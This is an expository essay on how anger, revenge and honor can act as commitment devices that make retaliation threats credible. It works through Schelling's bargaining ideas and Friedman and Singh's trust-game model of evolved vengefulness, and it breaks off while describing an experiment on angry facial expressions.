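# Revenge, Honor and Anger as Commitment Devices

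## Why a threat to retaliate needs something behind it

A commitment device binds someone in advance to do something they would otherwise prefer not to do when the time comes. Examples include a general burning the bridge behind his own army and a saver putting money into a retirement account with a stiff penalty for early withdrawal. Since the late 1980s, a number of economists and psychologists have argued that anger and the desire for revenge work the same way. On this account, these emotions drive people to retaliate after an injury even when retaliating does them more harm than good. Others can foresee the retaliation, so they are less likely to inflict the injury. If the account is right, it explains why natural selection left humans with a motive that so often hurts the people who act on it. It is also relevant to honor codes, blood feuds and wars fought over insults.

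A threat is credible if its target expects it to be carried out should he ignore it. Suppose a neighbor steals one of your sheep and eats it. Going after him will take a day and may get you a broken arm, and it won't bring back the sheep. If you care only about your material payoff (what you gain or lose in resources or reproductive success, apart from how you feel about the outcome), you will let the matter drop. The neighbor can work this out before he steals anything, so even if you have sworn to break his legs, your threat isn't credible. Deterrence, which means preventing future harm by leaving whoever does it worse off, therefore fails even if you are much stronger than he is.

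Someone with a vengeful disposition would go after the neighbor anyway. A vengeful, or vindictive, person is consistently willing to accept a loss in order to harm someone who has harmed him. He need not be trying to deter anyone and may want only retribution, which means harming an offender because the offense deserves it, whatever the consequences. The puzzle is how such people came to exist. Friedman and Singh (2009) observe in *Equilibrium vengeance* that indulging a taste for vengeance generally lowers one's material payoff, so unless something offsets that loss, less vengeful people should have replaced them by now.

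### The trust game

Friedman and Singh set out the problem with a small game for two players. Player 1 moves first and either stays out or trusts Player 2. If Player 1 trusts, Player 2 either cooperates or betrays. The payoffs are material ones:

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 trusts, Player 2 cooperates | 1 | 1 | 2 |
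| Player 1 trusts, Player 2 betrays | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Game theorists solve games like this by backward induction. They start from the last decision, work out what a self-interested player would do there, and then move back to the decision before it. Player 2 decides last, and only if Player 1 has trusted. Player 2 gets 2 by betraying and 1 by cooperating, so Player 2 betrays. Player 1 can foresee this, so she is choosing between −1 if she trusts and 0 if she stays out, and she stays out. Both players end up with 0, although both would have preferred to get 1 each.

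Player 2's untrustworthiness hurts him, because Player 1 never gives him the chance to exploit it. He would gladly promise to cooperate, but a promise doesn't change the payoffs, and when his turn came he would still get 2 by betraying her and only 1 by cooperating. Letting Player 1 retaliate after a betrayal doesn't help if retaliating also lowers her own payoff. She would already be at −1, so a self-interested Player 1 wouldn't retaliate, and Player 2 knows it. The players need a way for one of them to change, in advance and for certain, what he or she will want to do at the end.

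### Schelling on binding oneself

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, made this the center of his theory of bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

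Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, used a house sale to show why a threat needs something behind it. A buyer wants a house for $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay up to $20,000, so announcing that he will go no higher than $16,000 achieves nothing. Suppose instead that he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000 to him. He would now refuse to pay more, so the seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also noted that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet.

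In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) used the word "threat" only when a person says he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, because you would want to call them. Telling him that you will shoot is a threat, because shooting him would never leave you better off. You may still benefit from committing yourself to shoot beforehand, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, and it is more likely to work the more certain you are to act.

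Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. A driver who threatens to smash his new car into another driver's old one will get his way if the other driver believes him. Similarly, revenge often ruins the avenger, but it can still deter if people expect it. However, the penalty that the threatener attaches to backing down must be large enough to make him prefer carrying out the threat. In one of Schelling's examples, a player saves 2 by backing down, so he will still want to back down if the penalty is less than 2. The other player sees this, so the threat fails and the first player has only imposed a loss on himself.

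Schelling considered several ways to create such a penalty, including staking one's reputation, signing a contract, and handing the decision to an agent whose job depends on carrying out the threat. He also mentioned in passing that a person might pretend to a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to himself, though he thought this option "most readily available to the truly revengeful."

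### Emotions as guarantors

The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank took up the idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and *Passions Within Reason* (1988), respectively. They proposed that truly revengeful people deserve more than a passing mention as an oddity. In a 2017 review, *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, the psychologists Reed and DeScioli credit Frank with the full evolutionary version, in which natural selection shaped passions such as rage, jealousy, sympathy and love to act as internal commitment devices. On this view, rage backs a threat as the $5,000 bet backed the buyer's offer, except that there is no third party to buy off.

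*Emotions*, a chapter of teaching notes by Collins, gives a numerical example. A company earns 2 from giving a customer bad service and 1 from giving good service. The customer threatens to complain. After bad service, complaining would leave her with −1 and keeping quiet would leave her with 1, so she would keep quiet, and the company ignores the threat. If she also gets satisfaction worth 3 from complaining, then complaining is worth 2 to her and keeping quiet is still worth 1. The company now expects her to complain, so it provides good service. The satisfaction has to exceed what she saves by keeping quiet, which is 2, just as Schelling's penalty did.

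But natural selection does not count satisfaction. If this customer ever does have to complain, her material payoff is still −1, however good she feels. The whole material return on her temper has to come from the bad service that she never receives. Some simple bookkeeping makes the requirement exact. Say that people harm a meek person *m* times in a lifetime and a vengeful person *v* times, that each harm costs the victim *H*, and that each act of revenge costs the avenger a further *R*. The meek person loses *mH* and the vengeful person loses *v*(*H* + *R*). The vengeful person comes out ahead only if

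*v*/*m* < *H*/(*H* + *R*).

If revenge harms the avenger as much as the original injury did, a vengeful disposition has to prevent more than half of the attacks that a meek person would suffer. If it does three times as much harm, the disposition has to prevent more than three quarters of them. *R* has to cover all the harm the avenger suffers from taking revenge, including any from the other side's response.

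To deter aggressors, a vengeful disposition must therefore be hard to switch off and visible to other people. If either condition fails, aggressors have no reason to treat the vengeful person differently, so *v* equals *m* and the vengeful person only loses more.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks because, as Schelling pointed out, once a threat has failed, its purpose is gone and both sides would like a way out of it. A target who can foresee this will look for loopholes beforehand, and any he finds weaken the threat. The largest loophole would be the avenger's ability to calm down at will on noticing that revenge no longer served any purpose. The theory therefore gives a use to anger's resistance to reason, the feature moralists have most complained about. It also explains why avengers would think about what the offender deserves rather than about deterrence, since someone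 who hits back only to deter has a reason to stop once deterrence has failed, unlike someone who wants retribution. Reed and DeScioli point out that people often do not know what their emotions are for. Disgust, for example, protected people against infection long before anyone had heard of microbes.

Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, object to Frank calling anger a "commitment device." They reserve the term for an action someone takes with the intention of making a commitment stick, and nobody gets angry with that intention. They argue that calling anger a device splits the person into a strategist and a separate creature whose feelings the strategist exploits. This is a fair point about usage, but it does little damage to the evolutionary claim, in which selection shaped anger and the person need not strategize. Their more serious objection is that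 a commitment resting on feeling alone is unreliable, because the only penalty for abandoning it is more feeling, and feelings fade. They discuss an alcoholic who tapes his demotion letter to the liquor cabinet because he expects his shame to wear off. Anger fades too, so a victim who will calm down within days is not much of a deterrent.

Schelling noted that people give up flexibility needlessly when they make a commitment the other side cannot see. A temper is harder to see than a bet written down in front of witnesses, though it does have outward signs. In an experiment that Reed and DeScioli describe, a player whose demand was otherwise hard to believe got better offers by showing an angry face. But people who only looked vengeful would get the same protection without the drawbacks of being vengeful.

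### Reputation in repeated dealings

A more ordinary reason to retaliate, which requires neither anger nor a taste for revenge, is that you will meet the same people again. Suppose that after each round of the trust game there is a probability *p* of another one with the same partner, and that Player 1 never again trusts a partner who has betrayed her. Player 2 can betray her now, collect 2, and get nothing afterwards, or he can cooperate every time and expect a total of 1/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more.

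Retaliating at a loss can make sense on the same terms. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more effectively than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect for future accidents. The threat is credible because carrying it out has long-run value for the company, even when this particular lawsuit loses money. From outside, this may look just like vindictiveness, although the company isn't acting out of anger.

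Fessler and Quintelier use two imaginary suicide bombers to distinguish commitment that comes from emotion from commitment that comes from concern for reputation. One is outraged at how his people's oppressors have treated them and longs for vengeance. The other has recorded a video announcing his plan, and he and his family will be ostracized if he backs out. Both may go through with it, the first because of his own feelings and the second because of what others would do to him if he didn't. Some writers call both kinds "subjective" commitment. Fessler and Quintelier think this is a mistake, like calling a man committed to his work when he does it only for the wages.

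The two explanations predict different behavior when there is no future to protect. A forward-looking agent stops retaliating in the last round, against a stranger he will never see again, or when nobody will hear about it, while an angry one carries on. Friedman and Singh grant that repeated interaction can support cooperation when dealings between two people are symmetrical, predictable, frequent and ongoing, but they argue that humans specialize in one-off opportunities with many different partners, which repetition does not cover. *Predictable and predictive emotions*, a paper on promises and apologies between strangers, starts from the observation that unrelated people often develop enough trust to profit from a single exchange. This is hard to explain by repetition alone, but it isn't decisive, because a mind that evolved among people who nearly always met again might treat every encounter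 as though there could be another.

### What would count against the theory

The inequality above shows what evidence would count against the theory. The theory would be in doubt if people known to be vengeful were attacked as often as anyone else, or if their revenge provoked enough counter-revenge to cancel the gain. It would also be in doubt if anger flared when an audience was present and retaliating carried little risk, but died away otherwise, because anger would then be a way of managing reputation rather than a commitment to retaliate. Even if angry people do get their way, anger may not have evolved for that reason, since a trait can have useful effects that played no part in its origin.

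Threats might also work because anger depends on expectations. In *Credible Threats* (2025), a paper that combines theory with an experiment, people become frustrated when something bad happens that they did not expect, and frustration leads to aggression. A message can therefore affect behavior by shifting expectations, even where standard analysis predicts that talk will have no effect. This fits the idea that anger backs up threats, but it makes the backing less dependable than a fixed disposition would be. If surprise produces the anger, people who have come to expect ill-treatment may not get angry enough to retaliate, and their threats would deter less, although they most need the protection.

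The remaining objections concern how vengefulness could have started and how it could have lasted. Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, call these the threshold problem and the mimicry problem. A slight taste for revenge harms the avenger and deters nobody, so it is hard to see how selection could have carried a population from no vengefulness to enough to deter. Once there is enough, selection should favor mimics, who look vengeful but avoid the harm of taking revenge. Unless mimics are kept rare, threats lose their force, including those from people who would carry them out.

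## How visible vengefulness can spread in a population

The inequality in the previous section assumes fixed rates of attack on vengeful and meek people. In a population, both rates depend on how many people are vengeful. If hardly anyone is, an aggressor has little reason to worry about anyone he meets. If nearly everyone is, he has reason to be careful even with the meek, who are then protected without having to take revenge. A model of how vengefulness spreads therefore has to include both how the mix of people affects the way they treat one another and how that treatment changes the mix.

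### Indirect evolution

Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari introduced the usual method in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Reciprocal Behavior* (1992). Economists call it indirect evolution, because selection changes what people do only by changing what they want.

A model of this kind runs in a loop. People begin with various preferences, and some want things that don't raise their material payoff, such as hurting anyone who has cheated them. Each person does whatever best satisfies his own preferences, given what he can tell about other people's. This behavior determines material payoffs, and preferences whose holders earn more than average become more common. That changes the mix of people everyone deals with, so behavior changes too and the loop repeats. The mix stops changing when all the surviving types earn the same and no new type could earn more. Friedman and Singh compare this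 to a competitive industry, where firms enter, leave or change their products until all the remaining kinds of firm are equally profitable.

Friedman and Singh suppose that people learn how to behave through imitation and experience, and that their preferences also change mostly through culture, such as through family moral codes. Genes contribute capacities such as the capacity for anger.

The method assumes that behavior settles down much faster than preferences change, and this assumption can determine the outcome. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of players who gradually adjusted their strategies. Selfish learners accepted a change only if it raised their own payoff. Other learners tried to raise the pair's total payoff and to keep the two shares roughly equal. In a game where each player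 could give up 1 point to give the other 2, only about 6 percent of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating, but most pairs with one learner of each kind did. When the learning rules evolved about as fast as the strategies, selfish learning still won. When they evolved more slowly, other players had time to respond to the unselfish rule, and it often displaced the selfish one. None of these players was vengeful, but a taste for revenge also needs time, because it benefits its holder only after others have learned to take it into account.

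### A taste for revenge in the trust game

Friedman and Singh add a final move to the trust game. After a betrayal, Player 1 can inflict a loss of *h* on Player 2, at a cost to herself of *c* per unit. She also gets satisfaction worth *v* ln *h* from doing so, where *v* now stands for how vengeful she is. Her utility after a betrayal is

−1 − *ch* + *v* ln *h*.

The logarithm means that each extra unit of harm pleases her less than the one before. When she has inflicted *h*, a little more harm is worth *v*/*h* per unit to her, and she gives up *c* per unit to inflict it. She stops when these are equal, at *h* = *v*/*c*. In total she gives up *ch*, which equals *v*, so *v* measures both the strength of her taste for revenge and how much she gives up to satisfy it.

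Betrayal therefore gives Player 1 a material payoff of −1 − *v* and Player 2 a material payoff of 2 − *v*/*c*. Player 2 can get 1 by cooperating, so betrayal leaves Player 2 worse off once *v* exceeds *c*. In Friedman and Singh's example, *c* is 0.5 and a vengeful person has *v* = 2. If someone betrays her, she gives up 2 to inflict a loss of 4, which leaves her with −3 and her betrayer with −2.

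If Player 2 always knew *v* and nobody made mistakes, a Player 1 with *v* above *c* would trust, Player 2 would cooperate, and both would get 1. She would never have to take revenge, so her vengefulness would not lower her payoff. Friedman and Singh suppose, however, that 5 percent of the time a player does the opposite of what he or she intended. Player 1 might twist an ankle and have to depend on someone she meant to avoid, or Player 2 might oversleep and let down someone he meant to help. They also suppose that Player 2's impression of whether Player 1 is vengeful or meek (*v* = 0) is wrong 10 percent of the time.

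What each type earns then depends on how Player 2s react, and this depends on how many Player 1s are vengeful:

| Vengeful share of Player 1s | What Player 2s try to do | Meek: betrayals per act of trust | Vengeful: betrayals per act of trust | Meek payoff | Vengeful payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3.6% | Betray everyone | 95% | 95% | −0.045 | −0.140 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Betray anyone who looks meek | 86% | 14% | −0.036 | 0.418 |
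| 13.6% to 75% | Betray just over half of those who look meek | 50% | 10% | 0 | 0.570 |
| Over 75% | Cooperate with everyone | 5% | 5% | 0.855 | 0.760 |

The payoffs are averages over all encounters, including those in which Player 1 stays out and gets 0. Friedman and Singh print two conflicting values for the vengeful payoff in the third row, 0.608 and 0.665, but their formula gives 0.570.

In the second row, Player 2s can tell the vengeful from the meek fairly well. The meek expect betrayal, so they try to stay out and lose a little through accidents. Vengeful people trust, and Player 2s cooperate with them 86 percent of the time. The vengeful therefore earn far more than the meek, and their share of the population grows.

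As the vengeful share of Player 1s grows, looking meek becomes a less reliable sign of being meek. The truly meek still trust only by accident, so they are scarce among those who trust. Once 13.6 percent of Player 1s are vengeful, someone who trusts and looks meek has a one in four chance of being a vengeful person whom Player 2 has misjudged. Betraying a vengeful person loses Player 2 4, so his expected loss is 1, exactly what he gains by betraying. If any more Player 1s were vengeful, he would rather cooperate. But if Player 2s always cooperated, all the meek would start to trust as well, and Player 2s would again gain by betraying people who look meek. The result is the compromise in the third row, where some of the meek trust, Player 2s betray just over half of those who look meek, and vengeful people still do better than the meek.

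When vengeful people make up 75 percent of the population, one in four people who look meek is really vengeful, even if every meek person trusts. Above that share, Player 2s cooperate with everyone. The two types then differ only after an accidental betrayal, when vengeful people spend 2 on revenge and meek people do not. The meek therefore earn 0.855 and the vengeful 0.760, so the vengeful share shrinks.

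So the vengeful share rises when it is somewhat below 75 percent and falls when it is above. At exactly 75 percent, a Player 2 facing someone who looks meek does equally well by betraying or cooperating, so some can betray while others cooperate. When about 8 percent of Player 2s betray people who look meek, the two types of Player 1 earn the same amount, about 0.733. Meek people are then betrayed 11.4 percent of the times they trust, and vengeful people 5.7 percent of the time.

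These figures agree with the inequality in the previous section. A betrayal lowers Player 1's payoff from 1 to −1, a loss of 2, and taking revenge lowers it by another 2. A vengeful person should therefore do as well as a meek one when her disposition prevents half of the betrayals that the meek person would suffer, and here it prevents exactly half.

### Why people do not become a little less vengeful

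So far *v* has been fixed at 2, but any value above 0.5 makes betrayal unprofitable. Someone with *v* = 1.9 would deter just as well and lose less by taking revenge. Someone with 1.8 would do better still, and vengefulness might keep falling in this way until it no longer deterred anyone. Friedman and Singh think that many earlier models have this weakness. In *Introduction to the Evolution of Preferences* (2001), the economist Larry Samuelson asked whether the preferences in such models would survive against a full range of alternatives, and whether they would survive if other people observed them imperfectly.

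Friedman and Singh answer both questions at once. A less vengeful person is harder to tell apart from a meek one, so they let the misperception rate *a* depend on *v*:

*a* = ½ exp(−*kv*²).

Player 2 misjudges Player 1 about half the time when *v* is near zero and almost never when *v* is very large. The number *k* measures how perceptive he is. Someone who becomes slightly less vengeful now loses less by taking revenge but is betrayed more often, and *v* settles where the two effects balance. For it to settle at 2, *k* has to be about 0.31, which makes the misperception rate 14 percent instead of 10. With *c* and the error rate as before, about two thirds of Player 1s are then vengeful, and both types earn about 0.71.

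In the model, if Player 2s become more perceptive, vengeful people become milder, because a weaker temper is enough to get noticed. They become so much milder that Player 2s misjudge people more often than before. If taking revenge harms the avenger more, the vengeful share goes up, because each avenger does less damage to the betrayer and it takes more of them to make betrayal risky.

Friedman and Singh show that the mixed population also survives under more general payoffs and various other formulas for misperception. But if the misperception rate falls too slowly as *v* rises, as it does with *a* = 1/(2 + *kv*), no long-run equilibrium includes vengeful people. They tentatively suggest that a stronger temper then does too little to make a person recognizable. The result therefore depends on how much easier it is to spot a very vengeful person than a slightly vengeful one, which the model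 doesn't determine. The result would also weaken if mimics raised the misperception rate. Friedman and Singh don't prove that a population would reach the mixture from a different starting point, but in their simulations, populations that started nearby seemed to approach it on average over time.

### Why a population without vengeance stays that way

In the first row of the table, Player 2s betray everyone, including people who look vengeful, because vengeful people are so rare. Suppose 3 in every 100 Player 1s are vengeful. With a misperception rate of 10 percent, Player 2s will see 2.7 of these 3 as vengeful, but they will also see 9.7 of the 97 meek people that way. Only about 22 percent of the people who look vengeful really are, which is below the 25 percent needed to make betrayal unprofitable.

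Everyone therefore tries to stay out, and a Player 1 who trusts by accident can expect to be betrayed. A meek person then loses 1, and a vengeful one loses 3. Vengeful people earn −0.140 on average and the meek earn −0.045, so the vengeful die out. Friedman and Singh prove that a population with no vengeful people is always a long-run equilibrium of their model, however little the avenger loses by taking revenge and however perceptive Player 2s are. Everyone would do better in the mixed population of the example, where the meek earn about 0.73.

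Whether a few vengeful people can escape this trap depends partly on how others interpret their behavior. The first two rows of the table overlap, so either outcome is possible when between 0.2 and 3.6 percent of Player 1s are vengeful. If vengeful people trust on purpose and Player 2s understand that only the vengeful do so, one vengeful person in 500 is enough to start the process. But if nobody trusts on purpose, Player 2s will assume every case of trust is an accident and keep betraying.

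### The threshold problem

The newcomers in that example arrive with *v* = 2. Friedman and Singh think that vengefulness, like height or running speed, usually changes in small steps, and this makes it much harder for vengefulness to get started. Consider someone with *v* = 0.25 when *c* is 0.5. After a betrayal, she gives up 0.25 of her own payoff to reduce Player 2's by 0.5. He still gets 1.5 by betraying her and only 1 by cooperating, so he betrays her as he would a meek person, and she gains nothing from her revenge. Payoffs fall as *v* rises from zero, and they don't start to recover until *v* is close to *c*. Selection that works in small steps would push a population starting on the low-*v* side of this dip back to meekness.

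Huck and Oechssler offered a way round the problem in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations* (1999). As Friedman and Singh summarize it, vengeance can survive in small groups because a vengeful person can reduce other people's fitness by more than his own. What counts for selection within a group is how someone does compared with the rest. Suppose that an avenger spends *v* to inflict a loss of *v*/*c* on one member of a group of *n* people. The average loss among the other members is *v*/*c* divided by *n* − 1, and this exceeds the avenger's own loss if

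*n* − 1 < 1/*c*.

If revenge harms its target ten times as much as it harms the avenger, he does better than the others in groups of up to ten. With *c* = 0.5, as in the earlier example, he does so only in a group of two. Even a very small *v* satisfies the condition, and nobody has to recognize the avenger in advance, so there is no threshold to cross. However, the advantage is only relative, and everyone involved in the revenge ends up worse off. The advantage disappears in a large population, and it would not help a family whose main competitors were other families.

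Friedman and Singh's own proposal, in their 2004 paper, relies on deterrence. In a small group, the same people meet repeatedly and sometimes swap roles, so a Player 2 who betrays someone also loses her future cooperation. Let δ be the weight he puts on the next encounter, taking into account both how likely it is and how long he has to wait for it. Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − δ) to him in total. Betraying is worth 2 − *v*/*c* now and nothing later. He cooperates if

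δ > (*c* − *v*)/(2*c* − *v*).

With a meek partner, δ has to exceed one half, as for repeated dealings in the previous section. With a partner whose *v* is 0.25, it only has to exceed one third. Her mild temper would not deter Player 2 by itself, but combined with the existing deterrent, it deters every Player 2 whose δ lies between one third and one half.

If accidental betrayals happen 5 percent of the time, a *v* of 0.25 lowers a vengeful player's payoff by only about 0.0125 per encounter, while winning over a Player 2 who would otherwise have betrayed her raises it by about 1. On these rough figures, the first step toward vengefulness is a net gain if slightly more than one group member in a hundred is close enough to the margin to be swayed by it. Friedman and Singh add that members of a small group can punish a culprit at little loss to themselves by telling others, who then take their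 business elsewhere, and this lowers both *c* and the threshold.

This seems a more plausible beginning than relative advantage alone, since people in small groups deal with each other repeatedly and usually know who has a temper. But it makes vengefulness a supplement to ordinary reciprocity, and by itself it does not explain why anyone would take revenge on a stranger.

### Revenge on outsiders

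Friedman and Singh (2003), in *Negative Reciprocity*, consider revenge among strangers. An outsider cannot easily find out how vengeful a particular person is, though he may know the reputation of her family or village. Every member benefits if outsiders think the group is vengeful, but a member who takes revenge bears all the resulting losses herself. Each member would therefore do best to leave revenge to the others, and if everyone did this, the group would lose its reputation.

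The solution they propose is that the group has a norm about how much revenge its members should take, and that members who depart from it lose status. Someone with lower status gets a worse plot of land or a less desirable marriage. This costs the group as a whole very little, because somebody else gets the better plot. In the 2004 paper, Friedman and Singh set the penalty at (*n* − *v*)²/(2*t*), where *n* is now the level of vengefulness that the norm prescribes and *t* is the group's tolerance. If outsiders betray a member with probability *b* per encounter, revenge costs her *bv* on average. Her total cost is lowest when

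*v* = *n* − *tb*.

Members therefore take somewhat less revenge than the norm prescribes, so the norm has to be higher than the level the group needs. In Friedman and Singh's illustration, a norm of 3 might correspond to an actual level of 2. They assume that norms that raise the average fitness of a group's members spread at the expense of other norms, through imitation, migration or conquest. They conclude that selection among groups would bring actual vengefulness to the level that serves the members best.

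This part of the theory requires stronger assumptions than the trust game did. Groups have to stay distinct long enough to develop reputations, outsiders have to know those reputations, and members have to keep enforcing the norm. Friedman and Singh think enforcement is the easiest condition to meet because members deal with one another every day. They acknowledge that biologists have long disputed explanations based on selection between groups, but their own explanation concerns customs, which a group can copy from a more successful neighbor.

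### How far the argument generalizes

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player. If preferences with higher material payoffs spread faster, the population will therefore never come to consist only of people who maximize their material payoffs.

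A bias can benefit the person who has it by changing how a rival behaves. Suppose two firms with no costs each decide how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their combined output. If both maximize profit, each produces one third and earns about 0.111. Suppose instead that the owner of one firm is overconfident and acts as though each unit sold brought in an extra 0.1. If his rival did not react, overproducing would reduce his profit by only 0.0025, because small departures from the most profitable output barely reduce profit. But a rival who knows about the bias will produce less, and the overconfident owner then earns 0.120. If a bias provokes a reaction that hurts the person who has it, a small bias in the opposite direction will usually help him.

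The theorem does not solve the threshold problem. The rival firm adjusts its output smoothly, so it responds to even a tiny bias. But Player 2 in the trust game has only two options, and a slight taste for revenge does not change his choice. The theorem also does not favor vengeance in particular, since the useful distortion in a given game might be overconfidence or kindness. Heifetz and colleagues also show that payoff maximizers need not prevail when people observe one another's preferences imperfectly. Friedman and Singh note that this second result requires, among other things, a limit on the size of perceptual errors, and that their own model does not meet this condition.

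Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya examined observability more directly in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They paired people at random and varied how often one could see the other's preferences. Wang and Wu summarize the findings in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2026). If people always see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can survive. Intuitively, newcomers who recognize one another can cooperate among themselves while treating everyone else as the existing population does, so they outperform any population with inefficient outcomes. If people never see each other's preferences, self-interested behavior persists. These results also hold when people almost always or almost never see each other's preferences, respectively.

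Vengefulness is a disadvantage when others cannot see it, because it harms its owner and protects her no better than meekness would. The only exception is a population in which nobody ever betrays anyone, even by accident. Vengefulness would do no harm there, so selection would not remove it. Even a low rate of accidental betrayal is enough to make selection favor the meek.

The effect of learning about other people's preferences depends on how much each signal reveals, as well as how often people receive one. Dekel and colleagues found that a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing strategy alone, can become unstable if people occasionally get a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences, even if such signals are very rare. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that when the signal reveals almost nothing about the other person,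 all strict Nash equilibria remain stable, however often people receive it. By analogy, one unmistakable outburst of rage might change how others behave more than years of ambiguous signs of irritability.

In all these models, people meet at random. Wang and Wu let people choose their partners, and they find that cooperation can survive even when preferences are private. The successful types care only about dealings with their own kind, in which they want the pair to do as well as possible. Because they gain nothing from anyone else, they leave other partners and end up together. Leaving also protects them against bad partners. They often lose less this way than by taking revenge, but it works only if other partners are available.

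## How others recognise a vengeful person, and how bluffers and provokers exploit it

In the trust game, Player 2 sometimes mistakes a meek person for a vengeful one, but only by accident. Mimics are meek people who deliberately encourage this mistake by scowling, talking about old grudges and hinting that they punished the last person who crossed them. Friedman and Singh warn that unchecked mimics could eliminate vengefulness.

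### What mimics do to avengers

Harmless butterflies that look like poisonous ones raise the same problem. Memorial University's *Batesian Mimicry in butterflies* gives the textbook case. Monarchs feed on milkweed, which makes them distasteful, so a scrub jay that eats one vomits and afterwards leaves both monarchs and the similar-looking viceroys alone. This protects viceroys only while they are scarce relative to monarchs, since a jay that has mostly eaten tasty orange butterflies has no reason to give them up. (Some biologists reject the example, as the title of a letter in *Nature*, *The viceroy butterfly is not a batesian mimic*, makes plain, but the principle doesn't depend on it.)

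The trust game has a similar tipping point. Suppose that mimics look exactly like avengers. Player 2 will cooperate with people who look vengeful as long as more than a quarter of them are, which means fewer than three mimics for every avenger. While this holds, the two types get the same treatment, but a mimic earns 0.855 per encounter and an avenger 0.760, the same as the meek and the vengeful earned when Player 2s cooperated with everyone. Mimics therefore multiply. Once they outnumber avengers by more than three to one, Player 2s start to betray anyone who looks vengeful. Each betrayal hurts an avenger more than a mimic, because taking revenge lowers the avenger's payoff further. So avengers die out fastest just as looking vengeful stops deterring betrayal, and mimics then do no better than other meek people.

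Avengers and mimics belong to one population, so successful mimics take avengers' places in the next generation, whereas viceroys don't replace monarchs because they are a separate species. A mimic does better than an avenger even if he is the only mimic in the population. Avengers can therefore last only if faking is burdensome or often fails. In this example, a small burden is enough. While Player 2s still trust the signal, a mimic's advantage is only 0.095 per encounter, so a pretense that lowers his payoff by more than that isn't worth keeping up.

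Friedman and Singh look to small groups to solve the problem of mimics, who appear vengeful but don't take revenge. Small groups might help because a mimic's neighbors find him out the first time he lets an injury pass.

### When deception evolves too

The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson raised a more general objection to models that simply assume people can see one another's preferences. Tightened lips may reveal anger, but both the expression and its connection with the feeling evolved, and there are many examples of mimicry among animals. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) quotes this objection and takes a first step toward answering it with a model in which preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together.

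Everyone in the model has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Sophistication lowers fitness, because brain tissue uses energy and learning to deceive takes time away from learning other things. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences and can make him believe anything about what she will do. If she fails, or if the two are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium.

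Non-selfish preferences can survive only if they produce efficient behavior, which maximizes the total material payoff. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found this for people who always see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin show that it remains true in almost all games even if deception is easy and takes few resources, provided that equally sophisticated people can still see each other's preferences.

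Cheating must also fail to pay. Let *g* be the most that someone could gain by departing from the efficient behavior while her partner sticks to it. Let *k* be what it costs her to become sophisticated enough to deceive, and *q* the probability that a deception works. In a population of unsophisticated cooperators, a deceiver gains *g* a fraction *q* of the time, but she bears the cost *k* every time. She does no better than the others if

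*g* ≤ *k*/*q*.

Heller and Mohlin call the lowest value of *k*/*q* across all levels of sophistication the effective cost of deception. They prove that, if players can hold an opponent below the efficient payoff, a uniform pattern of behavior can be stable exactly when it is efficient and *g* is no larger than this cost.

In a game where each of two players can give up 1 to give the other 2, both get 1 if both give. Someone who accepts the gift and gives nothing gets 2, so *g* is 1. If a deceiver's skills cost 0.3 per encounter and work half the time, the effective cost of deception is 0.6, which is less than *g*, and deceivers can invade. If the skills work only a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 1.2 and cooperation is stable.

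The cooperators in Heller and Mohlin's proof have something like a taste for revenge: they are content to cooperate with anyone who cooperates, but want to punish anyone who doesn't. In the stable population everyone cooperates, so they lose nothing by having this taste, and nobody learns to deceive. In Friedman and Singh's model, accidental betrayals keep happening, so avengers keep taking revenge at a loss to themselves. A mimic can do better than a real avenger by looking fierce and then not retaliating, without cheating anyone. So the condition *g* ≤ *k*/*q*, which keeps out people who pass for cooperators, would not by itself protect avengers from bluffers. Bluffing brings in much less per encounter than cheating does, but it may also take much less skill.

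Heller and Mohlin give liars a lot of power, because victims in their model never learn to distrust a convincing story. But they also assume that people see each other's preferences perfectly when nobody is lying, which no one can do with a stranger.

### Whether an angry face can be trusted

If an honest signal has to be hard to fake, the face is a natural place to look for one. "Our facial expressions are relatively more difficult to control than our words," the psychologist Lawrence Ian Reed says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014) tested whether an angry face makes a threat more effective.

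The experiment used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. Before deciding what to offer, each proposer saw a written threat and a film clip of an angry or neutral face. Some threats came with a demand for an even split, and others with a demand for 70 percent of the money. Humintell's *Body Language in Negotiation*, a post on a company blog, reports more than 870 participants, all online.

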